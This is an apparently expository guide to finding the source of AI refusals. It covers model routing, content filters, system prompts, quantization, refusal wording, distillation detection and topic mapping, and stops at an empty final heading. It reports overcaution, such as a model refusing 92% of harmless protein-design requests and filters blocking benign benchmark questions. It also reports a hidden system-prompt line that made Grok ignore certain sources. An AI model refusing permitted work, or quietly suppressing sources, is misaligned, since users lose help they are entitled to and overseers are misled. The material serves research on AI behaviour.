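Some products send sensitive requests to a different model from the one the user chose, so a refusal may reflect that other model's training. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes such a system for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Automated monitors sent suspicious requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, and the API's request logs recorded which model had responded.

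According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, automatic switching from a Fable model to another model is on by default in the apps, but API customers have to turn it on. The apps show a notice when a switch happens, and the new model stays selected for the rest of the conversation. The classifiers that trigger a switch also check files, memories and search results, so text that the user never typed can cause one. Each test request should therefore start a new conversation with nothing attached.

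In the API, the response includes the name of the model that produced it, which is very reliable evidence. The usual marker of a switch can be missing. Once a conversation has switched models, Anthropic remembers this for about an hour and may send later requests straight to the replacement. Those responses lack the marker because no model declined those requests, so an investigator who checks only for the marker would attribute them to the wrong model. Leaving automatic switching off in the API avoids this and records the original refusal.

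Routing in ChatGPT was harder to see. In September 2025, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models for a single message on a sensitive or emotional topic, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that users had identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety". A model's answer about which model it is should be trusted less than a name that the server supplies.

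Refusals can also depend on the account, and testing can change how a provider treats it. If an organization repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organization loses access to the model. A refusal map that starts with harmless requests and ends with dangerous ones could therefore show a rise in failures unrelated to the topics. Randomizing the order and repeating a few harmless controls throughout will expose this. If the controls start to fail, the later results should not count. Special access has the opposite effect. OpenAI notes that how its cybersecurity models behave depends on the approved organization and project, so results from an approved project may not apply to ordinary users.

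### System prompts and the Grok incident

The usual sign of a system prompt is that an app refuses a request that the API answers, since investigators supply their own system prompt in the API. Something other than the weights may be causing the refusal, but the app might also have different filters or a different version of the model. Investigators can test the effect of instructions directly in an API by trying several system prompts, as Weidener and colleagues did.

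The diagnosis is much easier when the system prompt is public, as a case from February 2025 shows. For a short time, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, stopped using sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI lets users read Grok's system prompt, and several people on X found a new line in it telling Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had edited the prompt without asking for confirmation. Babuschkin also said that the company reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk had not been involved.

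The evidence that the prompt caused the behavior is strong, because anyone could read the instruction and it matched what Grok did. Fortune questioned Grok for its article and got the answer that Musk "amplifies disinformation", which would be surprising if xAI had trained Grok to avoid the subject. The evidence about who made the change and why is much weaker, because it rests on xAI's word.

If the prompt had been secret, outsiders would have seen only a sudden change. Many would probably have blamed the new model's training, since xAI had released Grok 3 the week before. A typical refusal map might have missed the change. Grok was instructed to leave out certain sources, not to decline the question, so a judge that sorts responses into refusals and answers could have labeled the result an answer.

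### Sudden changes on a date

A sudden change in responses suggests that the provider altered something, but the date rarely shows what. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published on October 27, reports that the update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behavior. Tests on this subject in early September and mid-October could have detected a real change in the model. But OpenAI had also begun testing its router for emotional conversations in late September, so either change could have explained the difference.

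The timing of a failure can even point to the wrong component. In *Azure OpenAI Model Upgrades* (ShwetaI, 2025), a Microsoft employee describes moving an application from gpt-35-turbo to gpt-4o-mini, after which the old prompts began to fail. The 400 errors came from Azure's content filter, not the new model.

Release notes can help explain a change in refusals. Anthropic updated its biology classifier for the Fable models on August 6, 2026, first on its own platforms and later on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A jump in biology refusals that appeared on Anthropic's API that day, but not yet on the other companies' platforms, would have suggested that the classifier was the cause. Google does not update its adjustable filters for a model version it has already released, so those filters are an unlikely cause of a later change in that version's refusals.

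### The R1-1776 quantization case

The way a provider stores a model can also change its refusals. Quantization rounds a model's weights, for example from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, so that the model takes up less memory and is cheaper to run. The rounding loses some detail but usually changes the model's behavior only slightly.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, refuses many questions about subjects that the Chinese Communist Party censors. Perplexity, an American AI company, trained the model further to remove this censorship and called the result R1-1776. Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* describes an evaluation of the 70-billion-parameter version on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, with human annotators and language-model judges.

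Rager and colleagues examined that version with their automated search for refused topics. At 16-bit precision, it gave a factual account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the crackdown, but at 8-bit precision it skipped its reasoning and replied that it could not answer. Rager and colleagues report that Perplexity's public API used the 8-bit version for a time.

That API's refusals came from the model's weights, but they probably originated in DeepSeek's training, and Perplexity's later training had suppressed them without removing them. The full-precision model's answer is evidence against two conclusions a user of the API might reasonably have drawn, that Perplexity's training had failed or that the company was censoring the topic on purpose. The two explanations offered for why quantization brought the refusals back are both guesses. *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes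 censored again after quantizing* suggests that the new behavior was brittle enough for rounding to disrupt it. A comment in the same discussion proposes that quantization partly restored the original behavior because DeepSeek trained R1 at 8-bit precision, but that fits the tested model less well, since it was built on Llama.

Rager and colleagues could compare the two versions because the weights are public. With a closed model, outsiders can't choose the numerical precision and may not know it. So a refusal that comes from the weights can still be an unintended effect of how the model was deployed, and it may reflect training that a later developer tried to undo.

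### Which comparisons to run

The order of the comparisons matters, because the early ones are cheap and rule out causes that would confuse the later ones.

1. Check the response for codes and for the name of the model that answered. If a code names a filter, record the response as a filter block. If another model answered, record the response under that model's name.
2. If neither sign appears, repeat the request several times in new conversations, without memory, tools or attachments, and mix in harmless controls. If the controls fail as well, the cause is probably the account or an outage.
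3. Send the request through the API with a short, neutral system prompt, using the same model version as the app if possible. If only the app refuses, check its published system prompt and look for differences in filters, routing or version.
4. Compare the refusal rate with earlier results for the same version, and check the provider's release notes for changes to the model and its classifiers. If the version has stayed the same, look for a change in the surrounding system or in how the provider runs the model.
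5. If the weights are public, run the model at full precision. If several cloud companies offer a closed model, compare them. Agreement between them makes a filter or storage format specific to one company less likely.

If the model still refuses in ordinary text after these checks, training is the most likely source, though a provider could be applying the same hidden instruction everywhere.

Sometimes the only accurate label for a refusal is "source unknown". This is the case when a code is vague, when two documented changes happened at about the same time, when the only evidence is an old screenshot of behavior that has since disappeared, or when the app and the API disagree and the provider keeps the system prompt secret. The investigator should keep these cases in a separate column and analyze the map twice, once counting them as trained refusals and once leaving them out. If a conclusion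 about the training holds in only one analysis, the evidence is not strong enough to support it.

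## What refusal wording shows about training responses and their source

Suppose a model declines the question "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Some mixtures release toxic gas. Would you like tips for removing limescale instead?" This response contains an apology, a statement of inability, a reason and an offered alternative. The developer may have taught all four together in one set of written responses, or the model may have learned the apology from one source and the offer from another. An investigator trying to infer what the training responses looked like should therefore record each part separately and count how often it recurs.

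### Extracting templates

The investigator starts with the refusals the model wrote, excluding filter blocks, and makes a working copy with uniform capitals, spacing and apostrophes. A placeholder replaces any words taken from the request, so that "I can't give advice on mixing cleaners" and "I can't give advice on storing fuel" count as one form. The investigator then sorts the copy to find which forms repeat exactly.

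The original text is worth keeping because unusual characters can be evidence of where training responses came from. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's o1 and o3 use characters outside the basic ASCII set unusually often, and that models trained on o1's outputs come to do the same. Curly apostrophes are also outside that set, so cleaning the text can remove this kind of evidence.

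One simple way to group near-identical refusals is by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Li and colleagues used it with a cutoff of 0.8 to remove near-duplicate requests from their test, and the same cutoff can be used for refusals. In their study, GPT-4o usually refused with "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." A common variant adds "but". The two versions share eight of nine words, a similarity of 0.89, so they belong in one group. Without the apology, the sentence shares only six of eight words with the original, a similarity of 0.75, so it would fall into a different group. Separating the apology from the rest of the sentence before grouping avoids this.

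An investigator can summarize how uniform a model's refusals are by counting the distinct forms it uses and calculating the share that take the most common form. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) reports both figures for its models' responses. As with refusal rates, counting requests is better than counting responses, because repeated responses to one request are not independent. The investigator should also note which topics each form appears in, since a form that appears only in refusals about self-harm may come from training examples written for that subject.

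### How sixteen models phrase their refusals

Li and colleagues' August 2026 study is the most detailed comparison of refusal wording so far. It covers 16 models from six families, counting four models twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The team sent each of 200 harmful requests to every model once and collected 3,200 responses. They took 132 of the requests from SORRY-Bench and 68 from a public log of chatbot conversations, with at least ten in each of 14 harm categories.

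The taxonomy has three layers. The first records whether the model did all, part or none of what the user asked. If it did none, the second layer records the reason: inability, the model's rules, ethics (including harm and illegality), or no reason, which the researchers call a *bare* refusal. The third layer records whether the refusal is explicit or implied, and marks 11 features that can accompany it, such as an apology, a hedge, sympathy or criticism of the request. It also distinguishes offering an alternative from supplying one.

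OpenAI's GPT-5.5 applied these labels to the whole set. Two of the researchers had labeled 100 responses by hand, and GPT-5.5 matched their agreed label for the action on 95% of them. It matched their label for the reason on 94% of the 77 refusals among them. Agreement on the features was 97% for apologies and 96% for offered alternatives, but 83% for supplied alternatives and 81% for "normative suggestions", in which the model recommends something else as morally better. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found only six of the 20 normative suggestions that the humans had marked. The figures for apologies are therefore much more reliable than those for normative suggestions.

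The team also repeated the collection with 262 requests, about half of them new, on the 13 models still available. The feature rates moved by 3.4 percentage points on average, so small gaps between models in the table below may be noise. The table leaves out the reasoning versions. Each figure is a percentage of the model's own refusals, and the first two columns come from the counts that Li and colleagues published.

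| Model | No reason | Ethical reason | Apology | Offers an alternative | Supplies an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 8 | 94 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 73 | 40 | 52 | 66 |
| GPT-5.3 | 9 | 87 | 4 | 85 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 | 89 | 40 | 76 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 56 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 92 | 1 | 71 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 75 | 4 | 13 | 67 |
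| Grok 4.20 | 10 | 77 | 25 | 56 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 21 | 0 | 33 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68 | 18 | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 87 | 14 | 57 | 59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18 | 75 | 61 | 52 | 45 |

Across all 16 models, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited policy and 1% claimed inability. The three oldest models in the table, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, are exceptions. GPT-4o almost never gave a reason, and 72% of its bare refusals (about 104 responses, or two-thirds of all its refusals) were identical. Llama 3.1 8B usually wrote "I can't fulfill that request" and Llama 3.1 70B "I can't assist with that request". The study gives two different counts of bare refusals for Llama 3.1 70B, 105 and 154, and the second is the model's total number of refusals. For GPT-4o, the two counts differ by only one.

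Newer models give more varied reasons for refusing and have mostly stopped apologizing. Apologies fell from 94% of refusals in GPT-4o to 40% in GPT-5 and 4% in GPT-5.3. In Anthropic's models, they fell from more than 90% in Claude Opus 3 in early 2024 to zero in Claude Sonnet 4.6. If OpenAI had trained each model on its predecessor's refusals unchanged, the apologies should have persisted. OpenAI may, for example, have written new target responses or used a grader that scored refusals higher without an apology. So OpenAI's disclosure that earlier GPT models supplied synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra is only weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra's refusals use those models' wording.

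Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned its own role or its status as an AI in 68% of refusals, while no other model in the study did so in more than 10%. It also tended to supply an alternative without first offering one, while GPT-5.3 did the reverse. The Qwen models left the refusal implied in 22–34% of cases, which could reflect a policy of helping with a related task, or training responses that never contained the words "I can't".

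These habits don't identify a company reliably, though. Qwen3-32B apologized in 61% of refusals, but Qwen3-8B did in only 14%. The two Llama models had nearly the same feature rates but preferred different verbs. If Meta had trained both on one fixed sentence, both should have used it, so the difference suggests that their training data differed or that a later stage of training pushed each toward its own wording. Turning reasoning on changed the feature rates by only two points on average.

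Topic also affects wording. Refusals about suicide and self-harm contained the most sympathy and apology and the least criticism, although about 40% of them still criticized the request. Refusals about sexual and violent crimes were the most explicit and the least likely to offer an alternative. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same mix of topics, or a model that received more questions about self-harm will look more apologetic than it is.

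### What a fixed template suggests

If a refusal template comes from repeated target responses, how often the model uses it gives some idea of how common those responses were, because instruction tuning moves a model's probabilities toward the proportions in its training data. If 60% of the target refusals read "I'm sorry, I can't" and 40% read "I'm sorry, but I can't", a well-trained model sampled at temperature 1 will write them in roughly those proportions.

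Sampling at a lower temperature makes a model's most common refusal wording even more common. At temperature T, each token's probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. If two wordings have probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1, the first rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%, at T = 0.5, and it appears every time at T = 0. A wording that makes up 72% of a model's responses may therefore have been a much smaller share of its training data, and investigators should compare the uniformity of two models only at the same temperature.

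Reinforcement learning can produce a template without anyone repeating a sentence. Developers commonly penalize the model for moving too far from where it started. In theory, the best result under such a penalty gives each response y to a request x the probability

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the model before this stage, r is the grader's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two refusals begin equally common, the grader scores one of them higher by 0.2, and β is 0.05. The preferred form becomes e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the other and ends up with 98% of the refusals. A grader with a slight taste for short sentences could do this even if its designers didn't care how the model phrased a refusal.

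A third possibility is that the developer took the refusals from another model that already had a template. All three histories can produce the same sentence at the same frequency, so wording alone can't show which one occurred. Li and colleagues suggest that the templates of GPT-4o and the Llama models could be evidence of cruder safety training. A small set of repeated training responses could produce such templates, but so could a sophisticated grader that happened to favor one form. Templates are also common in other older models, and most refusals from Llama 2 and Gemma open with the same few words. Training on templates may affect how often a model refuses harmless requests.

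Varied wording is just as ambiguous. A model that declines the cleaning question because "some mixtures release toxic gas" may have learned from thousands of individually written explanations, or it may have learned only that a refusal should include a reason and generated this one from the question. Wording that stays the same across unrelated topics is better evidence of what the target responses contained.

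Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can go further. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* addresses a gap in refusal rates, which cannot show whether a model has learned to refuse in general or has learned one particular string. Its method takes a fixed bank of refusals and measures how probable each is under the trained model and under the base model. For a request x and a candidate refusal c, the score under model m is

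s(x, c) = (1/T) Σₜ log pₘ(cₜ | x, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁),

the average log-probability of the first T tokens, where T is at most 16. The researchers then subtract the base model's score. If the model has learned one string, that string becomes more probable while other refusals become less so. If it has learned to refuse in general, all the refusals in the bank become more probable. Because both models score the same texts, the comparison doesn't depend on which responses either happened to generate. Outsiders usually can't run this test on a closed model, since they have neither its base model nor the probability of a sentence of their choosing.

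Exceptions to a refusal template can be informative even when only the model's text is available. On emotionally charged requests, GPT-4o sometimes put "I'm really sorry to hear that you're feeling this way" before its usual refusal. OpenAI may have written separate training examples for people in distress, or the model may have learned the sentence from ordinary supportive conversations and combined it with the refusal by itself. If the sentence appeared with requests about self-harm but never with other sad subjects, separate examples would be the better explanation.

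### Grok and OpenAI's policy

Occasionally a refusal includes the name of its apparent source. In December 2023, shortly after xAI opened Grok to paying X subscribers, a security tester named Jax Winterbourne posted a screenshot of the chatbot declining a request because "it goes against OpenAI's use case policy". OpenAI, a competitor, had no part in making Grok. Winterbourne had been trying to get Grok to modify malware, according to Thalen's *Elon Musk's Grok AI accused of ripping off ChatGPT*. The Hindu described another screenshot in which Grok told a user to contact OpenAI's support team.

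Some users suspected that xAI had built Grok on OpenAI's code. In a December 9 reply reproduced by the Daily Dot, Igor Babuschkin of xAI said that the web is full of ChatGPT's output and that xAI had accidentally picked some of it up when training Grok on a large amount of web data. He called the problem very rare, promised to fix it in future versions and said that xAI had used no OpenAI code. Winterbourne disagreed that it was rare. TNN Support's *Elon Musk’s new AI bot, Grok, causes stir by citing OpenAI*, a repost of the start of an Ars Technica report, quotes the tester as saying it happened "quite frequently when involving code creation".

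xAI's explanation was plausible. By late 2023, people had been posting ChatGPT conversations online for a year, and many of those conversations contained refusals. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), a study of models that confuse themselves with other models, lists a type of error in which a model directs users to another company's links or documentation. It attributes this mainly to general training data that mentions popular services. Grok's referral to OpenAI's support team fits that description well.

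But deliberate distillation would explain the screenshots equally well. If xAI had collected answers from ChatGPT and trained Grok on them without removing OpenAI's name, Grok could have written the same sentence. The name shows that text from or about OpenAI's models probably reached the training data, but not whether it came through a web crawl or xAI's own requests to ChatGPT. Even a good refusal map would have settled only the argument about frequency. If Grok had cited OpenAI in a large share of its refusals about code, "very rare" would have been wrong, but web pages about programming could have caused that as easily as distillation.

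More than two years later, on April 30, 2026, Musk testified under oath at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. An opposing lawyer asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk first replied that AI companies generally do this. When pressed, he answered "Partially", according to a dpa report in The Sun Daily, *Musk admits OpenAI used to train xAI models* (2026). TechRound, citing The New York Times, gives the word as "partly". It also cites a Reuters report that Musk later called it standard practice to use other AIs "to validate your AI", which could mean checking a model's answers without training on them. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) describes the testimony as an admission of distillation "to some extent".

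The testimony does not show what caused the 2023 refusal. In these reports, Musk names no Grok version, date or stage of training. xAI could have started distilling after December 2023, in which case Babuschkin's explanation would still be correct. The testimony does make distillation a more plausible explanation, because xAI has now admitted to it. An investigator could reasonably treat the two explanations as closer in likelihood, but should still record the source of the refusal as unknown.

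Most borrowed phrases are less distinctive than a competitor's name. Llama 3.1 70B's refusal template matches GPT-4o's word for word, except that it leaves out the apology. This is weak evidence that Meta trained on OpenAI's refusals, because "I can't assist with that request" is ordinary English that many developers could have arrived at independently. How strongly a shared phrase suggests borrowing depends on how much more common it is in models trained on the suspected source than in models that weren't. As a hypothetical example, if 70% of the first group and 60% of the second used a phrase, finding it would raise the odds of borrowing by a factor of only 1.17.

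### Testing for distillation

Researchers have also tried to detect distillation from a model's responses in general. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt, used two measures. In the first, a language-model judge rated from 1 to 5 how closely a model's responses resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and content. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Alibaba's Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63. The second was an automated test that pressed each model to contradict known facts about its identity, such as which company made it. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 contradicted these facts most often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao hardly ever did.

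A high score on either measure can have other causes. Two models may write alike because their developers wanted the same kind of answer. The identity test has a bigger problem with base models, which have not yet learned an identity of their own. If a base model's training text contains ChatGPT conversations, it may continue them in ChatGPT's name. xAI gave this explanation for Grok. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B claimed to be another model in 29% of attempts, compared with 8% for the version trained as an assistant. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the figures were 21% and zero. Lee and colleagues concluded that base models show more distillation, but the lack of a learned identity could also explain these results. A low score doesn't rule out distillation either, since a developer can teach a distilled model its proper name.

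Later work confirmed that plain similarity is unreliable. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that neither the similarity of outputs nor how predictable one model's text is to another was enough to identify the teacher, the model whose outputs a student was trained on. Grammatical patterns did better than chance but left much room for improvement. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, trained 19 small students on the outputs of known teachers and tested whether several methods could pick the right teacher from four candidates. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. A standard measure of similarity in meaning was right every time when the teacher was Llama 3.3 70B, 17% of the time when it was Qwen3-8B, and never when it was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

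Their own method measures how much more probable each candidate teacher's outputs are under the student than under an earlier version of the student. It identified the right teacher for all 19 students and for seven publicly released models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough for the signal to appear. But the method needs token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide. It also failed completely on the released models when the researchers hid the teacher's reasoning and used only its final answers, which are often all that outsiders can see of a closed reasoning model. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates and tested a teacher they had not used to set the detection threshold, the method raised false alarms for five of the 19 students. Rawat and colleagues found signs that Alibaba's QwQ-32B had learned from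 DeepSeek-R1, but they call such results on models with undisclosed training preliminary.

A newer method works from text alone, and so suits closed models better. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, call it SCOUT. It replaces each word with its part of speech, so that "the old dog" and "a safe answer" become the same pattern, and counts sequences of three to five such labels. The average counts for each candidate teacher form its profile. After dropping the patterns that all candidates use about equally, SCOUT measures the distance δ between each of the student's responses and each profile. The final score for student S and teacher T is

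Z(S, T) = average over requests of [δ(S, T) − μ(T)] / σ(T),

where μ(T) is the average distance of the other candidates from T's profile on the same request, and σ(T) is the spread of those distances. The correction is needed because some models write in such a common style that everyone looks close to them. The lowest score indicates the most likely teacher, and SCOUT gives no answer if the runner-up is too close.

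SCOUT attributed all 12 models in its main test to DeepSeek-R1, their documented teacher, and did not attribute their two base models to it. The 12 had gone through further training after distillation, mostly reinforcement learning, so a teacher's grammatical habits can survive later training. With only five requests, SCOUT was right about 11 or 12 of them on average. But all 12 descend from the same two distilled models, so the test is narrower than the number suggests. In a separate test with three different teachers, SCOUT detected the teacher for 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation, and it made no false attributions when the true teacher was missing from the candidates. It is much less accurate when the candidates are closely related, and further instruction tuning can erase an earlier teacher's traces. Jang and colleagues warn that failing to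 detect a teacher does not show that the developer never used it.

*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) similarly attributed two models trained on GPT outputs to GPT, although one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama. For a commercial model with undisclosed training, the paper's method indicates which family the model most resembles, but does not establish that the developer trained it on that family's outputs.

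None of these tests was designed for refusals. An eight-word refusal contains only 15 sequences of three to five words, and a model that refuses with a template repeats the same 15 each time. The tests therefore use longer responses, often solutions to mathematical problems, and their results may not apply to safety training. A developer that distills another company's model for mathematics might delete every refusal from the data and write its own. Another developer might copy only responses on sensitive subjects, which a test based on mathematics could easily miss.

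### Anthropic's allegation about DeepSeek

Anthropic has accused a competitor of this narrow kind of borrowing. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), the company alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek. Most of the alleged activity concerned reasoning, programming and similar skills, but Anthropic also reports that DeepSeek had Claude produce "censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive queries", for example about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks the likely purpose was to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

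Anthropic, which makes this allegation, is a rival with a commercial interest in stopping the practice, and it uses the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips. Its evidence is stronger on who sent the requests than on what DeepSeek did with the responses, which Anthropic infers. Anthropic holds the request logs and says that account metadata allowed it to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, but it has not published the logs. The announcement doesn't give the number of exchanges on political subjects or name a DeepSeek model trained on them, and it is unclear whether "alternatives to queries" means that Claude rewrote the questions or supplied substitute answers.

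If the allegation is correct, some of DeepSeek's deflections on Chinese politics may be in Claude's words, but DeepSeek chose which topics to avoid. Anyone who inferred from the similar wording that DeepSeek had copied Anthropic's safety policy would therefore be wrong. The similarity would also be hard to notice, because a polite change of subject contains nothing as distinctive as a competitor's name. Anthropic identified the accounts from their internet addresses, payment methods and request timing, none of which an outside investigator can see, rather than from the wording of DeepSeek's models.

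## Finding which topics a model refuses

An investigator can find out which topics a model refuses by listing likely topics and measuring the refusal rate for each, or by searching for refused topics that nobody thought to list.

Searching for refused topics is useful because models sometimes refuse requests that researchers would be unlikely to include in a list of sensitive topics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) describe asking the Chinese model DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. DeepSeek refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Most studies still start with a fixed list because it lets researchers compare many models on the same requests.

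### How researchers build a fixed list

*SORRY-Bench* combined the categories from ten earlier safety data sets and split the vague ones, so that "illegal activities" became fraud, animal-related crimes and so on. Its researchers had GPT-4 sort the earlier requests into the new categories. Four of the researchers then read the requests that didn't fit any category and added or divided categories, repeating this until all four agreed the list needed no more changes. The revised version has 44 categories with ten requests each, down from 45 categories in the first release.

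The earlier data sets were much less even. They contained more than three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm, so an overall refusal rate depended far more on how a model handled fraud. The team also wrote every request as an instruction. When they rephrased the requests as questions, the overall rate changed by 1 to 13 percentage points in the eight models they tested.

AIR-Bench 2024 instead takes its categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, according to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). Each category is therefore something that a government or company has already decided to restrict. This is useful for inferring training, because developers presumably have their policies in mind when they write safety data.

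AIR-Bench's categories also limit what it can find. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* points out that the benchmark's creators expect to update the categories but do not specify which risks might arise outside official frameworks. If a developer had secretly trained its model to avoid criticizing the company, AIR-Bench would probably have no category for it. The benchmark also tests single requests rather than conversations.

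### What category scores show

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected eight models' scores from the October 2025 edition of the AIR-Bench leaderboard. The maximum score is 1. Responses can receive intermediate grades, so the scores are not exactly refusal rates.

| Model | Overall | System and operational risks | Content safety | Societal risks | Legal and rights-related risks |
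|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

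The overall score is the unweighted average of the four domain scores, so the choice of domains affects the ranking. GPT-5 leads Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 0.93 to 0.90. Without the system and operational domain, Claude would lead by 0.93 to 0.91.

Seven of the eight models scored lowest on system and operational risks. The requests in that domain may be milder than the others, so the low scores don't show that developers neglected the subject in training. Comparing different models within a domain is generally safer than comparing one model's scores across domains, because the models all receive the same requests. GPT-5 scored higher in this domain than in any other, which is better evidence that OpenAI handled the subject differently, either in training or with a filter.

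The leading companies have released newer models since then, and fixed lists are becoming less useful for telling them apart. Stanford AIMS marks both *AIR-Bench 2024*, whose page covers 66 models, and *SORRY-Bench* as saturated, meaning that they no longer separate the best models well. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, six recent models refused between 60% and 98% of the requests in public sets of harmful requests. The study describes this as near the ceiling, although 60% leaves some room. Once a model refuses every request in a category, its refusal rate can't show whether its training included fifty examples on the subject or fifty thousand.

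### How the choice of categories shapes the map

Of the 56 models that the SORRY-Bench team tested in 2024, only Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request for legal advice. Some earlier data sets had no category for legal advice, so an investigator who relied on them would have missed this pattern.

Broad categories can also hide a refusal boundary. GPT-4o mostly answered requests for advice on adult subjects but refused every request to write sexually explicit material, in line with rules OpenAI had just published. If a single "sexual content" category had included both kinds of request, the refusal rate would have been somewhere in the middle, and GPT-4o would have looked inconsistent.

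A high refusal rate may mean that a model reacts to a whole field, including its harmless parts. Weidener and colleagues compared system prompts on 36 protein-design requests. With the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97% of the time, while DeepSeek R1 never refused. Claude Opus 4.7 also refused 92% of the time on the 12 harmless requests in the set, so the danger of the request made little difference. A map with one category for biology would hide this and suggest that Anthropic had covered dangerous biology thoroughly.

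Narrow categories avoid some of these problems, but each contains few requests. If a model refuses eight of the ten requests in a SORRY-Bench category, the 95% Wilson interval for its refusal rate runs from 49% to 94%. An investigator who wants to compare individual categories needs to write more requests for each.

Even an accurate refusal rate for a category doesn't show that the developer targeted that category, because a change aimed at one category can raise refusals in others. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes a way to edit a model's weights so that it refuses a chosen category. Before any edit, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, refused 54.5% of SORRY-Bench requests. After an edit aimed at health, it refused 87% of all requests, including 94% of those about crime (up from 64%). An edit aimed at hate speech raised the overall rate to 77%.

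The refusal rate on health requests rose from 10% to 50% after the health edit, but to 70% after an edit aimed at sexual content. Every rate for this group is a multiple of ten, so it may contain only ten requests, in which case the two edits differ by just two responses. The overall increases are harder to dismiss. Editing weights is different from ordinary training, but both can make a model more inclined to refuse in general. An outsider who saw only the edited model could not have known that health was the target.

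### Refusals nobody was looking for

*GlobeBench* (2026) came across 3,696 refusals from four Claude models while measuring how well models can simulate an environment in text, which no safety taxonomy would list as a sensitive topic. The rate was about 41% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, 64% for Claude Opus 5 and 80% for Claude Fable 5. The other 16 models had no refusals of this kind.

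Anthropic's API gave a reason for each refusal, and in 99.4% of cases it was a restriction on cyber content. The refusals therefore came from a filter and reveal almost nothing about what the models learned. Without these reasons, an investigator might have concluded that Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid simulations.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compared Claude Fable 5 with three other models on text benchmarks. The other three refused at most 0.4% of the questions. Claude Fable 5 refused so many that it ranked last on several benchmarks, but it ranked first on those benchmarks when the researchers counted only the questions it had answered. It missed 258 questions on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and the other three models all answered 215 of these correctly.

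Anyone who runs a large benchmark on a closed model can check the failures for refusals with almost no extra work. Many of these refusals may come from a filter rather than the model, though. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 5 appeared to refuse 23.6% of the harmless requests in a test called OR-Bench-Hard, but a filter caused almost three-quarters of those refusals.

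### A crawler for refused topics

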